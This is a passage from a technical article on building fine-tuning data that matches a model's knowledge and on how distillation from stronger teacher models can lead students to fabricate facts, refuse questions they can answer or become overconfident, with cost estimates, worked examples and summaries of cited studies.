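Human rewriting would be far more expensive. Becker and colleagues give no price for it, so this rough estimate assumes that a writer earns $20 an hour and needs three seconds to read each of the base model's answers. With 115 answers per demonstration, reading alone would take about 330 hours and cost about $6,600, 150 times the API fees. It would make more sense to have people do only the final rewriting, where the automatic editor turned jokes and working code into refusals. About 2,330 demonstrations had at least one claim removed. Revising them at a minute each would cost roughly $780, and much of that work would have to be repeated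 for the next model.

Becker and colleagues consider their method more useful as a precise diagnostic tool than as a complete recipe for preparing SFT data at scale. They say large training pipelines will need cheaper ways to estimate what a model knows. They also expect questions to be harder to write when an answer combines many facts, reasoning steps or unstated assumptions. They tested only the opening exchanges of English conversations. API fees of $12,700 per million demonstrations would hardly be an obstacle for a large developer. Quality may be the more serious problem, because nobody can read a million rewritten answers to find the editor's mistakes.

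### Ways to avoid starting again

A developer can keep the expert demonstrations as a master copy and filter them separately for each model. Becker and colleagues did this for Qwen and OLMo, and it raised the share of true claims in both. The developer can then restore any of the removed 85% that a new model knows. A developer who kept only the matched version would have no record of what was removed. FLAME and Evidence Rewrite don't allow this reuse for factual prompts, because they would need new answers from each model.

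The developer can also store the claims and questions, since neither depends on the base model. Reusing them would reduce the API fees for each further model from $43.98 to $14.36 for this collection. Becker and colleagues released these intermediate results along with the finished data. Their claim counts are identical for the two models, which suggests that they reused at least the list of claims. But any faults in reused questions would affect each new model too. For example, the questions that asked for both the city and the year when Warsaw became Poland's capital could again remove that date from the demonstrations for a model that knows it.

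A developer could save money by rechecking only some of the claims. If the new model is a larger member of the same family, it probably still knows most of what the smaller one knew, so the developer could question it only about the 8,199 unknown claims. That would cut the cost of judging answers from $10.92 to about $2.25. For an unrelated model, it might be safer to recheck every claim that drew mixed answers and assume that the new model also knows any claim with ten supporting answers. Becker and colleagues didn't test either shortcut, but someone could test the second using the answers they released for Qwen and OLMo. A developer could also question the new model about a random sample of the skipped claims. If it failed on 5% of a sample of 400, the true rate would probably be within about two points of that.

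Changing the training method can avoid the need to rebuild demonstrations for each model. If training rewards correct answers and penalizes errors in what the current model writes, there are no stored labels of its knowledge to become outdated. The invented biographies in Prereq-Tune should also work with any new base model, unless they are published and end up in its pretraining data.

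## Training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers

A model draws on its own knowledge when it writes demonstrations, so they closely match what it knows. They may fit another model badly, just as refusal data built for Mistral and Baichuan 2 was a bad fit for Llama 2. Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, involves some mismatch by design because developers usually choose a teacher that is better than the student.

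### Learning from the teacher's words or its probabilities

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student trains on those answers with ordinary SFT. The student sees only the words the teacher wrote. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can show the student more. Suppose that, at the point where the dark matter answer gives its figure, the teacher gives 0.9 to "85", 0.05 to "27" and 0.05 to everything else. A sampled answer will usually contain just "85", but the probabilities also show how likely the teacher finds the alternatives. Writing $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_S$ for the student's, the usual loss at each position is the forward KL divergence, a sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

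$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

If the teacher's answers are sampled directly from its probabilities, training the student on the text has the same effect on average as training it to match those probabilities, because the two expected losses differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. Matching the probabilities gives a less noisy signal, but it requires a teacher that exposes them and preferably one that divides text into the same tokens as the student. Developers using a closed model often have only its text.

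In 2023, Goldberg described a recent trend of training public base models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models. Developers now distill their own models too. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of small reasoning models made this way, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and Alibaba used distillation for the Qwen3 reasoning models with fewer than 32 billion parameters.

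Public datasets also contain teachers' answers. Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on a cleaned version of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations. The cleaned version keeps the users' messages but replaces the original replies with DeepSeek-V3's. Anyone who trains a smaller model on it is distilling DeepSeek-V3, even if they only wanted chat data.

### Goldberg's prediction, worked through on 100 questions

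Goldberg expected distillation to work well for teaching a model to follow instructions but badly for questions that depend on stored knowledge, because the student probably knows different facts from the teacher. The student learns to make facts up when only the teacher knows the answer, and may learn to refuse when only the student knows it.

Take an invented case of 100 questions and a teacher that refuses whenever it doesn't know the answer.

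| Who knows the answer | Questions | What the teacher writes | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 45 | The true answer | To answer from memory |
| Only the teacher | 35 | The true answer | To guess |
| Only the student | 5 | A refusal | To refuse a question it can answer |
| Neither model | 15 | A refusal | To refuse a question it can't answer |

Of the 50 questions the student doesn't know, the teacher answered 35 and refused 15. If the student can't tell these two groups apart, the blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe would match those rates. On new questions of the same kind, the student would answer about 70% of the ones it doesn't know. It would also refuse about 10% of the ones it does know, since the teacher refused five of the 50 that the student knows.

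On 100 new questions, the student would give about 45 correct answers, 35 wrong ones and 20 refusals, while the teacher would give 80 correct answers and 20 refusals. The student has copied how often the teacher answers, but only 56% of its answers are right, even though all of the teacher's answers were true.

Real teachers also make up answers. If this one never refused, it would make up the remaining 20 answers, and the student would learn to answer every question. On the five questions where the student was right and the teacher wrong, training would push the student toward the teacher's mistake.

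### What happened to real students

The prediction that the student will refuse questions it can answer has some support from an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which Llama 2 refused more of the questions it knew when trained on borrowed labels. But the borrowed data also contained more refusals overall, so the experiment only partly confirms that the student learns to refuse the particular questions the teacher can't answer. The student would also know few answers that a much stronger teacher doesn't, as in the invented case, where the five mistaken refusals matter less than the 35 guesses.

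*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande and colleagues, is an early study of training weaker models on a stronger model's answers. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. On more targeted tests, however, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that were common in the imitation data. They had learned ChatGPT's style far better than its factual accuracy. Goldberg's argument predicts this result, but the comparison doesn't separate facts the models already knew from facts they didn't.

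Yao and colleagues compared more recent students, all distilled reasoning models, with the base models they came from. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, whose authors chose questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Base model | SimpleQA before | SimpleQA after | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
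| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.8 | 5.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 7.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 | 16.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

Average accuracy over the two sets fell for all five models, though only the smallest had a large drop. None of the students gained much from a more knowledgeable teacher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, while its students scored between 3.9% and 16.9%.

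These scores count refusals and wrong answers alike, so they measure lost recall rather than fabrication. Yao and colleagues also trained probes to read a model's uncertainty from its internal states and found that distillation had erased part of that information. This bears on fabrication because a student model that has lost this information will have difficulty refusing the questions it would get wrong. By contrast, four models that went through both SFT and reinforcement learning answered more questions correctly than their non-reasoning counterparts.

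Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report that models distilled from R1 hallucinated more often on three benchmarks than the ordinary chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. One of the benchmarks asks the model to choose the correct answer from two candidates, which tests whether it can recognize correct answers more than whether it makes up false ones. The chat versions had also received training that the distilled models lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's answers.

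### When the teacher is wrong or too sure

The invented case assumed that the teacher knows its own limits. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested how well teachers tell right answers from wrong ones in *Distillation Traps and Guards*. They had a student write 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by comparing the teacher's probability for it with the student's. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student, a wrong answer outscored a right one for about half the prompts in MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and for 66% of those in SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. With a smaller teacher, Qwen3-8B, this happened for 60% of the SuperGPQA prompts. Length may explain part of this, because the score is summed over tokens, so a short wrong answer can outscore a long correct one.

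Zhan and colleagues list overconfident hallucination among the effects of such misleading signals on students. The clearest cases come from teachers they deliberately altered so that students would learn badly from them. These cases are evidence that a teacher's errors can lead a student to fabricate, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary distillation.

One proposed remedy is to soften the targets so that the student no longer learns to be certain of every word. Xu and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and others from 2025 on smoothed knowledge distillation, which replaces the single correct token with a spread of probabilities. The student is then trained to give that token a probability of, say, 0.6 instead of 1. How much this helps depends on whether the spread reflects the teacher's uncertainty or the student's. A teacher's probabilities will be spread out on facts that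 are hard for the teacher. But the teacher may well be confident on the 35 questions that only it can answer, and the student then learns to be confident on them too.

Soft targets can also pass on overconfidence. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports an example from AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The teacher's average confidence was 74.5%, but only 44.7% of its answers were right. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. A new student learned instead from the probabilities of a small network trained to read the answer from the teacher's internal states. It averaged 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, which cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 21 points to 6. This example tests algebra rather than factual recall, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026)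 calls the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents largely untested.

Softening resembles matching in one way. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) sorted facts by how uncertain a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 teacher was about them. For the most uncertain fifth, distillation pushed the student toward the true answer only about half as hard as ordinary training on the text did. Facts that are hard for the teacher are probably hard for the student too, so the pressure to state them drops roughly where a data builder would want it to. But the student also learns fewer of those facts.

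A developer who tracks only how closely the student agrees with the teacher won't notice any of these errors. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove this for a simplified network in which the teacher lacks one component of the truth. As that component becomes more important, the student gets further from the truth but stays exactly as close to the teacher.

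### Letting the student write and the teacher score

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. At every position, the teacher reads the prompt and what the student has written so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next token. The student then trains to reduce the reverse KL divergence, in which the two models have swapped places:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_{t} \sum_v p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

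Here $y_{<t}$ is the student's own text before position $t$. On-policy distillation trains the student on what to do after its own mistakes, which ordinary distillation doesn't do because the teacher's answers don't contain those mistakes.

In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify another advantage of having the teacher score the student's own text. They model a teacher that follows the right policy but makes a random error in a fraction $\eta$ of its tokens. An answer of $H$ tokens then has a $(1-\eta)^H$ chance of containing no error. With an error rate of 1% and 500 tokens, that is about 0.7%, or one answer in 150. They prove that if the student only imitates such answers, the number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the answers' length. If the teacher scores the student's own text instead, the teacher's earlier errors don't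 disrupt the rest of the answer, and the number needed grows at most with the square of the length.

In their experiments, the results depended on the training method and on how the teacher sampled its answers. In one experiment, the student had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, while the teacher made errors at a rate of 20%. The student learned nothing from imitation or from standard on-policy distillation, but it reached perfect accuracy with a variant in which it always wrote its most probable token. On grade-school math problems, where a 1-billion-parameter teacher trained a 270-million-parameter student, all the on-policy methods clearly beat imitation when the teacher sampled normally. When the researchers made the teacher's sampling so random that it got every problem wrong, only one version of their method still worked.

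The theory assumes that the student could learn the right policy and that the teacher's errors are random noise. Missing knowledge is a different problem. If the student has never learned the 85% figure, a less noisy training signal won't help unless training can also teach it the figure.

### Whether the teacher's scores close the knowledge gap

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested whether a student model learns new facts when a teacher model scores its answers. They collected 809 questions about events and facts from 2026, too recent for the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, to have learned. After some general chat training, the student answered 11.25% correctly. They made the teacher by training a copy of the student on the answers until it got 84.55% right. The student then wrote answers to the same 809 questions while the teacher scored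 them, and the student's accuracy fell to 9.64%. In a parallel test with a teacher trained on competition mathematics, the student's score on new problems rose from 17.4% to 23.9%.

The reason lies in how reverse KL weights its corrections. One training step changes the raw score for token $v$ in proportion to

$$p_S(v)\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) - \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}\right]$$

so a token that the student almost never produces hardly moves. Suppose the student gives 0.9 to "27", 0.001 to "85" and 0.099 to all other answers taken together, while the teacher gives 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Reverse KL pushes "85" up by about 0.009. Forward KL would push it up by the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.9, nearly a hundred times as much. Reverse KL does push "27" down, by about 0.2, but almost all of that goes to the other answers the student was already giving. The first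 effect of the teacher's correction is to replace one wrong figure with several.

Tang and Yang confirmed the role of the loss with invented facts. They made 25 lookup tables of random digits, then taught all 25 to the teacher and 20 to the student. After training with reverse KL, four students averaged 13% on questions about the five tables they hadn't been taught. Using forward KL instead, which they tried on two models, raised accuracy from 11% to 54% on one and from 33% to 94% on the other. Whether the teacher or the student had written the training text made almost no difference.

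The 13% score understates what the students learned, because each question needs four correct lookups. If errors were independent, a student that got about 60% of the lookups right would score 13%. This doesn't explain the result on real facts, where Tang and Yang tried only reverse KL. They also cite earlier work, SDFT, in which a student did learn facts on-policy from a teacher with extra information in its prompt.

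The student's behavior when it lacks the facts matters more for fabrication. On long chains of lookups in the missing tables, the students trained with reverse KL always kept to the teacher's format and carried each result correctly to the next step, but most of the results were wrong. One wrote 0135 where the table had 8135. They had learned to give complete, orderly answers with invented values. The task gave them no way to refuse, so we can't tell from it whether they would have.

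Judging by its loss, on-policy distillation could even discourage suitable refusals, because the teacher rates each token by how likely it would be to write that token itself, given what it knows. If the student starts to write "I don't know" in reply to the dark matter question, a teacher that knows the figure will probably give those words a very low probability, and the training will tend to make them less likely. Scoring with an answer key and a penalty for errors doesn't have this effect, because a refusal then scores higher than a wrong guess.

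It is also unclear how much of the improvement in reasoning comes from the teacher. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) found that students improved about equally whether they trained on all their answers or only on those with noisy scores. If students mostly get better at using abilities they already have, that would help explain why they pick up so few new facts.

### Teachers with private information

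In on-policy self-distillation, a developer deliberately creates a knowledge gap by using the same model as teacher and student and giving only the teacher extra material, such as a worked solution. This method needs no larger model. It matches the setup in the argument from imitation almost exactly, because the fact $h$ that the imitator never observes is a document in the teacher's prompt.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 725 competition problems. With only the question, the model solved 76.4% of them in at least one of eight attempts. It solved 95.9% when it also had the full solution, 99.4% with a plan of the solution and 99.2% with a list of subproblems. These much better solvers were worse teachers. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, students trained by them scored 56%, 56% and 63%, compared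 with a baseline of 66%. (The AIME has only 30 problems, so the smallest of these differences could easily be chance.)

The students also began to write phrases such as "the given solution" during the test, when they had not been given one. They learned to fabricate these references from the teacher's answers, where the phrases were true because the teacher did have a solution.

Du and colleagues looked for the source of the habit by letting the teacher continue the student's text at positions where the two disagreed strongly. Within 16 tokens, they counted 507 explicit references to the private material and 64 signs that the teacher was correcting an error. Such positions also have a disproportionate effect on training. In one set of answers, 3% of the tokens accounted for 52% of the total disagreement.

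A student can learn the teacher's certainty even if no phrase in the teacher's answers reveals it. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) analyzes a teacher that is more likely to be right because it has extra evidence. The student sees only the question but is trained to match the teacher's sharp probabilities, so its confidence comes to reflect how often the teacher is right. If a model gets 40% of a set of questions right without the evidence and 90% with it, the training pulls its stated confidence toward 90%.

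### Safeguards

The most direct protection is to filter the teacher's answers by what the student knows. Recall Rewrite does not require a human author, so a developer could question the student about the claims in a teacher's answer and remove those it doesn't know. NOVA, a 2025 method that Xu and colleagues cite, filters whole examples by how familiar they are to the model being trained. In the invented case, such a filter should catch most of the 35 answers that only the teacher knows. It would miss the five mistaken refusals, because a refusal contains no claims to check. To find those, the developer has to ask the student the original questions and check its answers against an outside source.

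Xu and colleagues' method, PRISM, brought small gains when the student was trained on DeepSeek-V3's answers, but it does little to protect against well-supported claims that the student has never learned.

*Distilling What Matters* (2026) describes a method that guards against the opposite error by skipping training examples on which the teacher seems less reliable than the student. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, the teacher's guidance gave a median improvement of 4% where the teacher was accurate and only 0.5% where it was uncertain. In the invented case, this method might protect the five answers that only the student knows, but it would still train the student on the other 35, because the teacher is more reliable on those. The researchers tested the method on instructions, code and mathematics and did not measure fabrication.

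Du and colleagues adjust the teacher's influence token by token. Where the two models disagree strongly, the teacher writes a short continuation and the student's average surprise at it, $L$, sets the weight of the correction:

$$w = \frac{L}{\beta}\, e^{\,1 - L/\beta}$$

The weight is 1 when the surprise equals a chosen value $\beta$ and falls to about 0.2 at four times that value. In a check of about 15,000 continuations, 91% of the most surprising ones depended on the private material. Combined with a rule that shows the teacher only the next steps of the solution, the weighting raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts to 72.5%, which is 6.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary self-distillation.

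A fact the student never learned is also surprising to it, so the same weighting might discount unknown facts without anyone listing them. But because $L$ is averaged over several tokens, a single unexpected number in an otherwise predictable sentence could still get nearly full weight. Du and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics.

A developer can also choose a teacher closer to the student's level. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several teachers and found that the student improved least with the highest-scoring teacher. That result concerns reasoning, but a closer teacher should also leave fewer questions that only the teacher can answer.

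In *DRAG* (2025), the teacher supplies evidence and a graph of related facts, and the student uses them to write its own answer instead of imitating the teacher's. As with demonstrations that include their sources in the prompt, this helps only if the student also receives evidence when a user asks a question. The teacher's evidence can also be wrong.
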